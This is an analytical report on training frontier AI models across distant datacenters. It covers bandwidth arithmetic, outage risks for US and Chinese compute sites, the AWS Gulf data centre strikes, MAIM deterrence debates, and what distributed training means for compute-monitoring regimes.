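OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because one could not supply enough computing power. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the extra computing power "was not available as part of one cluster". A companion page, *multicluster training*, quotes an OpenAI paper in which a large job can fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". That suggests the clusters are fairly close together, though the paper may not be describing GPT-4.5. A single grid failure could affect all the datacenters running such a job.

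Tootoonchian named fault tolerance as the main requirement for the next tenfold increase in scale, and wanted the network to work around its own faults without affecting the training software. OpenAI has since done some of this with MRC, a protocol it developed with Microsoft and several chip companies and announced in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around failed links and switches, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA*. This can keep a run going when a cable breaks, but it can't replace the chips at a site that has lost power.

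Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft links them with what it calls an AI WAN (wide-area network). It has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for this network, including older cables it already owned.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second (Tbps) in a 2025 speech quoted in *multicluster training*. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reported a plan for over 300 Tbps, with room to grow beyond 10,000 Tbps. It is unclear whether these figures apply to one connection or the whole network.

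There is less evidence that Microsoft has trained a frontier model over this network. The company said its sites support "one complex job" but did not name a model or report a step time or speed. On the day of that announcement in November 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the first phase in Wisconsin was not yet operating. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, told Microsoft's news site that companies need to train across regions, but also that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

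The best long-distance measurement comes from Nvidia, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. Training ran at over 96% of the speed it reached with all the GPUs in Chicago. The test shows that distance alone is a small obstacle to synchronous training. However, the test was small, since a 100 MW campus can run about 16 times as many chips, and Nvidia did not publish the link's capacity.

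| System | Distance | Link capacity | What the sites synchronise | Failures handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Not given | Not given | Gradients, every step | Machines, using copies in memory |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Not given | Not given | Gradients, every step | Slices of chips, by continuing without them |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Microsoft's Fairwater network | About 1,100 km | 300–400 Tbps | Not given | Not given |
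| Google's million-TPU clusters (2026) | Not given | Not given | Not given | Machines, by restarting from a checkpoint |
| Nvidia's test | About 1,000 km | Not given | Gradients, every step | None reported |

### Sending a trillion gradients over 1,000 km

If two sites were training a model together and every chip sent its gradients to the other site, the link between them would carry gradients for the same parameters thousands of times over. Nvidia's software avoids this with a hierarchical exchange. The chips at each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one portion of the parameters. Each chip then swaps its total with its counterpart at the other site and shares the combined result with the other chips at its own site.

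Only one full set of gradients therefore crosses the link in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that is:

10¹² × 16 bits = 16 terabits

The exchange takes this long:

time = distance × 5 microseconds per km + gradient size ÷ link capacity

The first term is only 5 milliseconds, so the result depends almost entirely on the second. The table includes the 3.2 Tbps connection that *GeoPipe* (2025) used for a training test over 120 km.

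| Link | Capacity | Time for one exchange | Compared with a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet line | 0.01 Tbps | 27 minutes | 320 times as long |
| *GeoPipe* test link | 3.2 Tbps | 5.0 seconds | Equal |
| Link sized for a 5% delay | 65 Tbps | 0.25 seconds | 5% |
| Microsoft's stated capacity | 400 Tbps | 0.045 seconds | 0.9% |
| Epoch AI's 23-site design | 6,000 Tbps | 0.008 seconds | 0.2% |

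The 65 Tbps figure is 16 terabits divided by 0.245 seconds, which is the quarter of a second allowed for the exchange minus 5 milliseconds of travel time. This assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange, but much of it can overlap with computing, as it did in Nvidia's test. If the software could spread the exchange over half of each step, 6.4 Tbps would be enough.

Actual delays can be longer than the map suggests. Light would need 10 milliseconds for a round trip over 1,000 km of fibre, but Nvidia measured 21, presumably because the cables took a longer route or the equipment added time. A few extra milliseconds per step hardly matter when the sites exchange only gradients, but delays of this length would rule out tensor parallelism between them. A 100-layer model with four exchanges per layer would spend at least two seconds waiting for signals for each portion of the batch it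 processed separately.

The fibre is cheap compared with the campuses it connects. Epoch AI estimates that laying it underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre. Each pair of strands carries 51 Tbps and adds $57 per kilometre, so a 1,000 km cable with the two pairs needed here would cost around $53 million, nearly all of it for digging. With 120 pairs, enough for 6,000 Tbps, it would cost $60 million. Two campuses of 100 MW each would cost about $6.4 billion at Epoch AI's prices for construction and server racks, so the cable would add less than 1%.

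Some researchers are much more pessimistic. *GeoPipe* calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because of their cost and poor utilisation. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls near-synchronous training infeasible over a wide area, and proposes hardware inside the network that would add up the updates in transit. But both papers consider links with limited capacity, often shared with other traffic. A company spending billions on two campuses can build or buy a better connection, while a customer renting a few hundred GPUs in two cities probably can't.

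### Epoch AI's 23-site design

Epoch AI applied similar arithmetic to a run drawing 10 GW, several times the capacity of the largest campus planned today. The design puts data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them in a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The sites pass partial sums of the gradients around the ring until each has the total. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, the gradients come to about 1,150 terabits, and exchanging them at 6,000 Tbps would take about 0.22 seconds, including travel time.

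Whether that is fast enough depends on the five-second step. A developer can make steps longer and exchanges less frequent by processing more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model very little. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to estimate a limit of 1.1 billion tokens per step, about 17 times the largest batch that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. At that limit, a run on 2,000 trillion tokens would need 1.8 million steps, and it would have to complete one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. If the true limit were half as large, the steps would have to be twice as fast and the links would need about twice the capacity.

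The estimated network cost of $410 million is probably too low. Epoch AI's price list includes fibre and switches but omits transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light. Each link would need 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at each end of every channel. The whole ring would therefore need 345,000 transceivers, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed price of $10,000 each. That is eight times the cost of the rest of the network but still under 4% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for constructing the data centres, so Epoch AI's conclusion still holds.

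Reliability is a more serious problem, because Epoch AI's 5% limit on lost time covers only communication. If each of the 23 sites were available 99% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be available together only 79% of the time:

0.99²³ ≈ 0.79

At 99.9% per site the figure would be 97.7%.

The design is also more precise than Epoch AI's earlier work. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a distributed network could supply 2 to 45 GW for training, and considered links of 4,000 to 20,000 Tbps. The later study predicted that companies would build single sites of up to about 1 GW and divide runs that needed more than 10 GW. Developers are already building larger single sites than that. Two campuses have passed 1 GW of IT power, and Microsoft plans more than 2 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin.

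### Whether single sites have been enough

When Epoch AI guessed in November 2025 that single-site training would remain the norm for two years, it started from Grok 4, which xAI had trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and assumed that the largest runs would continue to grow fivefold each year:

100,000 × 5 × 5 = 2.5 million H100e

It expected Fairwater Wisconsin to have about twice that capacity, leaving plenty of room.

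Halfway through the two years, the guess about capacity looks sound. The trend implies a run of about 500,000 H100e by now, and Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million. The margin will be smaller in the second year. With its present mix of chips, Colossus 2 would have about 1.8 million H100e when it reaches its planned power in 2027, but it could have 2.5 million if the remaining 285 MW went to Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI now doesn't expect Fairwater Wisconsin to reach full size until 2028. One or two delays could therefore leave no single campus big enough for the largest run, and even without delays, a campus may not be able to devote all its chips to one job.

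It is harder to tell whether developers have stayed on single sites. Google had split training runs among data centres before Epoch AI made its guess, but Epoch AI's 10 km rule would count those data centres as one campus if they were close together. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* reported that Microsoft, Google and others were building connected gigawatt sites that could share a run.

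*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, from August 2026, calls training across data centres increasingly common. Its two examples are the original Gemini and INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Neither is recent or comparable in size to today's frontier runs. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that cloud schedulers typically keep each job within one region. On balance, Epoch AI's guess has held up so far for training that spans distant regions. Companies have prepared for such runs, and an unannounced one may already have happened.

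### China's 40-city test network

China's Future Network Test Facility, which began operating on 3 December 2025, connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre. News reports said that it lets data centres up to 2,000 km apart work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data centre services company Introl, traces the 98% through another website to unnamed Chinese media. The article gives no model, number of chips or method of measurement, so the percentage can't be compared with Nvidia's 96%.

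The figures with a named source are those that Liu Yunjie, the project's director, gave to the South China Morning Post. One concerns a file transfer. Liu's team sent 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in under 1.6 hours, which works out at:

72 × 10¹² × 8 bits ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 gigabits per second

That speed is respectable for a research network, but it is only 1/650 of the 65 Tbps link in the earlier example. Liu's figure of 699 days over the ordinary internet assumes a connection of under 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home lines.

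The other figure is for training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Liu said each step takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. This compares the facility with a worse network, but testing the 98% claim requires a comparison with a single data centre. The telescope transfer does not support the claim either, because the gradients of a model with only 100 billion parameters come to 1.6 terabits, which would occupy a 100-gigabit link for the entire 16 seconds. The facility may well have faster links than the one Liu's team used for that transfer, or the sites may exchange less than the full gradients.

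Nvidia's result makes a figure close to 98% believable for a modest test with good links. Such a test would still be weak evidence about frontier training, which depends on how many chips each city has and how much capacity connects them. Connecting forty cities to a network also doesn't mean that all forty are training one model. Introl says the design has no single point of failure, but that is the company's own analysis, and it describes no test in which a city dropped out.

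The network's fast links might also help developers use idle chips at scattered sites for work that needs little synchronisation. Chinese media have reported that up to 80% of new computing capacity stands idle at some facilities.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to divide

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of such work. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so any group of chips that holds a copy of the model can do it without communicating with other groups. Only the chips that update the model need to exchange data constantly, as in synchronous training, and a developer can keep those chips on one campus.

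The traffic between sites is correspondingly light. The attempts travel as text: a hundred million tokens at four bytes each are only 0.4 gigabytes. The updated model is much bigger, but it has to cross the link just once per step, and these steps are longer. If a trillion-parameter model takes a minute per step and the chips can go on generating with the old copy while the new one arrives, the link needs:

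16 terabits ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 0.27 Tbps

The synchronous example needed about 240 times as much.

*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement in what it presents as a realistic production case, where a company wants to use spare inference chips in a second data centre for reinforcement learning. At first, every group of chips there fetched its own copy of the updated model over the slow link, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step. The researchers then had one group of two GPUs fetch the model and the other groups copy it over the fast local network. The first group waited 2.5 seconds and the others less than half a second, which shortened the step to 60 seconds.

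Microsoft's long-distance network may carry a good deal of this kind of work. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the jobs it will distribute, along with the initial training of models, so a single project could use both Fairwater campuses without sending gradients between them. Ontiveros and colleagues observe that training after the initial stage takes up a growing share of computing power and does not need all of that power in one place.

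Because the sites do different work, the effect of an outage depends on which one fails. If a site that only generates attempts loses power, the run loses the attempts in progress there and continues with fewer attempts per step, or with slower steps. If the campus that updates the model fails, learning stops until the developer restarts the updates elsewhere. Until then, the other sites can do little except generate attempts from a model that is no longer improving.

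## How the layout of each country's sites affects the cost of an outage

If the largest AI campus in the United States went offline, the country would lose roughly 6% of its AI computing capacity. China would lose a similar or smaller share if its largest known campus went offline. The company using the lost campus could fare much worse, because it can't count on getting anyone else's chips. Campuses in both countries also cluster in regions where one event could disable several of them, as happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

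### What disappears with the largest site

Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power, or 7.9% of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Its share of American computing capacity depends on a national total that nobody publishes, but the database allows a rough estimate. The five largest campuses have 4.85 million H100e between them, about 1,100 per megawatt. If the other 94 sites had the same ratio, all 99 would have 17.2 million. If those 94 held only H100s, the total would be 12.6 million. The database covers about 46% of the world's capacity, and the United States has about 72% of that capacity, so the American total lies between these two figures:

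12.6 million ÷ 0.46 × 0.72 ≈ 20 million H100e

17.2 million ÷ 0.46 × 0.72 ≈ 27 million H100e

Colossus 2, with 1.475 million, therefore has 5.5 to 7.5% of American capacity. The coverage figure is uncertain, but the share is unlikely to be much higher, because coverage at the top of the interval (79%) would mean the world has no more capacity now than at the end of 2025.

The database is a much worse guide to China, because the three Chinese campuses with published estimates hold only a small part of the country's chips. It therefore overstates China's dependence on its Bayin Ulanqab campus, which has 123,000 H100e, or 52% of the total for those three. Epoch AI estimates that the campus reached its present size in December 2025. At the end of that month, China had about 1.9 million H100e, including smuggled chips, and Bayin Ulanqab had about 6.5% of them. Given the uncertainty about smuggling,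 the share could be from 4 to 8%. It is probably lower now, since China has acquired more chips. If China has a tenth of the world's current capacity, as the customs data suggest, its stock is 2.7 to 3.7 million H100e and Bayin Ulanqab's share is 3 to 4.5%.

For a single developer, the result can be completely different. Epoch AI put xAI's holdings at the end of 2025 at around 660,000 H100e. Suppose that none of those chips were at Colossus 2, and that the company, now SpaceXAI, has since bought chips only for that campus:

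1.475 ÷ (1.475 + 0.66) ≈ 69%

The share would be higher if Colossus 2 already held some of the 660,000, and lower if the company has expanded elsewhere. OpenAI depends less on a single site. Stargate Abilene had 206 MW at the end of 2025, about 11% of the 1.9 GW OpenAI reported for all its computing. If that total triples again in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, Abilene's current 824 MW will be about 14% of it.

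Google is even more spread out. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts its share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly a quarter, which would have been about 5.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. None of its known campuses is among the five largest, so none has more than 769,000 H100e.

| Whose capacity | Site lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 5.5–7.5% |
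| China, three campuses with published estimates | Bayin Ulanqab | 52% |
| China, whole stock at the end of 2025 | Bayin Ulanqab | about 6.5% |
| SpaceXAI, November 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 70% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 (by power) | Stargate Abilene | about 11% |
| Google, end of 2025 | Any known campus | under 14% |

The similar percentages also represent very different amounts of computing capacity. Colossus 2 alone has more than three quarters as much as all of China had at the end of 2025.

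### Whether a developer can move its run

A training run belongs to a company, so the remaining 94% of a country's computing capacity is little help to a developer that has no right to use it. To continue the run elsewhere, the developer needs a copy of the run's state, the training data, and enough suitable chips.

The run's state and training data are fairly easy to arrange in advance. The state of a two-trillion-parameter run is about 32 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 43 minutes. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is 120 terabytes and would take under three hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, both would arrive within a day and a half. This assumes that a copy of each survives outside the lost site.

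Finding replacement chips is harder. If SpaceXAI lost Colossus 2 halfway through a 100-day run that used the whole campus, the remaining 50 days of work would take about 112 days on 660,000 H100e, and any other work on those chips would have to stop. OpenAI could probably move an interrupted run to its other sites, but only by cutting back on experiments or service to customers. Renting replacements is difficult when chips are already scarce.

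The replacement chips also have to run the developer's software. Moving a run between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs requires rewriting and retesting the code that makes it efficient. The problem is worse for Chinese developers who move from Nvidia to domestic chips. A run designed for Zhangbei's Nvidia H20s, for example, could not simply restart on Bayin Ulanqab's Huawei chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented, unstable and full of bugs, and expects developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

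The layout of a country's sites matters more the longer a site stays down. A developer can wait out a three-day outage, but damaged power equipment can take years to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes wait five years. A new American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips.

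They also estimate that a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A three-month outage would therefore cost almost $600 million in revenue, before subtracting the savings on electricity. Opening the same data centre three months late would cost only about $180 million over its life, because most of the revenue is only delayed. At the same monthly rate, an outage at a campus the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $2.5 billion a month.

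### Sites that can fail together

If the 14 Texas sites other than Abilene average 120 MW, as sites outside the top five do, the state has about 2.5 GW in total. On the same assumptions as before, that is around 11% of American computing capacity, so a statewide failure would remove nearly twice as much capacity as losing Colossus 2.

Inner Mongolia is similarly important to China. Bayin Ulanqab, Horinger and the first phase of Galaxy together have 260,000 to 270,000 H100e, assuming Galaxy uses Huawei's 910C. That is 7 to 10% of China's probable current stock. The campuses are in the neighbouring cities of Ulanqab and Hohhot, so one storm or transmission failure could affect all three. Both regional figures are probably too low, because they leave out sites that analysts have not found or measured.

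The two countries' planned sites differ in layout much more than their existing ones do. The five largest planned American campuses are in five different states. In China, four campuses in Inner Mongolia (Bayin Ulanqab, Horinger, Galaxy and DeepSeek's reported campus) account for about 2.1 of the 3.3 GW in the known pipeline. If developers build everything on schedule, China will depend more heavily on one region than it does now.

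Distance keeps local weather and grid faults from affecting several sites at once, but the sites can still share other causes of failure. Many American developers have installed gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list about 460 MW of turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee, 400 MW of planned generation at Meta's sites in Ohio, and turbines for part of the first phase at Abilene. A grid failure in one state would not affect the others, but a widespread gas shortage or a defect in a common turbine model could affect all three. Replacements for large turbines would take two to three years or more to arrive.

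Developers also have to balance resilience against easy communication between sites. Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska are close enough for high-capacity links, which makes it easier to train one model across them, but the same storm could reach several. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are much less likely to be hit by the same storm, but a training run across them depends on 1,100 km of fibre, possibly along a single route.

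Using the same chips everywhere makes a training run easier to move but exposes every site to the same faults. Huawei's 910C is the main chip at both Bayin Ulanqab and Horinger, so a serious fault in its software could disable campuses with different owners and separate power supplies. Chips vary more between companies in the United States, though Colossus 2 and Abilene both use Nvidia's B200 and B300.

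A break in chip supply would affect all of a country's sites, but more slowly than other shared failures. Chips already installed would keep running, but operators could not replace broken ones or rebuild a lost site. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Both countries depend on Taiwan, so if Taiwanese production stopped, neither could count on buying enough chips to recover from a large loss.

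### The damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The clearest case of a correlated regional failure came in early March 2026, at the start of the Iran war. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said that Iranian drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

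AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centres meant to back one another up. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who had copied their systems to a second zone could lose both copies. Computing, storage and database services had major outages.

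If each of three zones were unavailable 1% of the time and failed independently, two or more would be down together for this share of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

That is less than three hours a year, but the actual outage has lasted for months. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, which was wider than the first reports suggested. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) described the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

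AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. A training run whose data centre was destroyed could likewise resume elsewhere from a checkpoint stored far away. A checkpoint in a second building nearby protects against a fire, but in this case it might have been lost with the original.

The strikes affected general cloud computing services, so they are not direct evidence of how an outage would affect a frontier training run. Moving a website to another region requires little spare capacity, while moving a run of several hundred thousand chips could require most of a campus.

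### Spreading sites across borders

Sites in several countries are less likely than sites in one country to be hit by the same grid failure, storm or war. For this reason, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should pool their territory and power supplies, and that such a coalition would be more resilient than any one member.

The other members could not currently absorb the loss of a large American campus. Europe's known sites combined appear to have less capacity than New Carlisle, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known sites in operation. The UAE can build quickly, but in the authors' model an 18-month delay caused by war would drop it to fourth of the ten countries compared. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the worldwide build-out, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment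 in AI.

Foreign sites also add a political risk. A host government can tax, inspect or restrict a data centre, and the country that supplies the chips may impose its own conditions. A power failure in Inner Mongolia would not affect the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia, but the developers could lose access to them under the American rule of November 2026, even if no equipment fails. Spreading sites within one country avoids most of these risks. It works best in a country as large as the United States or China, where sites can be over 1,000 km apart.

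### Whether vulnerable data centres deter a race

Some strategists think it may be useful for data centres to remain vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to race ahead. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

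Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. China then acts to prevent it, delaying American AI by at least six months. Finally, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold:

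0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The layout of data centres matters most to the third claim, because a country that can continue training at other sites has less reason to back down. If dispersal halved the probability of that claim from 60% to 30%, the result would fall to about 13%.

Critics of deterrence by sabotage think the layout of sites could have a large effect on the cost of an outage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could move a training run to other facilities, rebuild the lost ones, or decentralise training. A state that doubts sabotage would work has less reason to threaten it, especially when the threat could itself start a war. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could credibly threaten the other's hundreds of AI-related sites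 without resorting to nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier development still requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily. A country could protect its projects, but doing so would take time and money away from research. On this view, deterrence has some effect even if the rival keeps going.

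The two sides also disagree about whether dispersal would make war more or less likely. Mazarr recommends it, along with backup capacity and stronger defences, because a country that can survive a first strike has less to fear and its rival has less to gain by striking. He compares this to the protected nuclear forces that each side kept for retaliation during the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a rival might see a hidden, heavily protected programme as a bid for dominance and act early. One reader, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggests that states that value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralised.

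At present capacity, Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when applied to individual developers than to whole countries. The United States would keep more than 90% of its computing after losing its largest site, but SpaceXAI might keep less than a third. Based on Epoch AI's trend, the largest training run now needs about 500,000 H100 equivalents, which only a few known campuses can supply alone. Developers could combine several big sites, as Google already does, but nobody has shown that hundreds of small ones can train a frontier model.

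That advantage may not last. Microsoft and others are building networks that would make it easier to move or divide a training run, and they have commercial reasons to do so whatever governments decide about deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves present MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to agree on inspections and other forms of verification.

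### What dispersal does to a count of 100 MW campuses

Spreading training across many sites also makes it harder to judge a country's training capacity by counting large campuses. The table shows how much IT power a run of 500,000 H100e would need on different chips, and the fewest sites that could host it if each stayed below 100 MW.

| Chip | IT power needed (MW) | Sites below 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
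| Nvidia H100 | about 725 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 413 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 143 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 890–1,040 | 9–11 |

Five 83 MW sites with B200s could supply as much computing as one 413 MW campus, but a count of campuses over 100 MW would include none of them. With good fibre links, the five sites could train one model together. With Rubin chips, two such sites could match the campus. A fixed threshold in megawatts therefore misses more computing as chips improve, even if distributed training does not.

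Distributed training matters to governments because some proposals for controlling AI depend on finding large clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines a regime in which states would prohibit training above a certain amount of computing and move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Most AI computing capacity is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes such a regime easier to enforce. Distributed training could undermine it by combining clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

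As one response, Barnett considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that they cannot hold a large model. The limit would have to be very low, because a two-trillion-parameter model in training fits in the memory of roughly 170 B200s, which need only about 0.35 MW. Governments could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to find and inspect many more sites.

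More efficient algorithms cause the same problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 413 MW of B200s today would need 138 MW in a year and 46 MW in two, assuming the training run takes equally long.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. It also describes how a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Chip sales and customs records would still show roughly how much computing power a country had, since they don't depend on the size of its buildings, but they would not show which buildings were training the same model.
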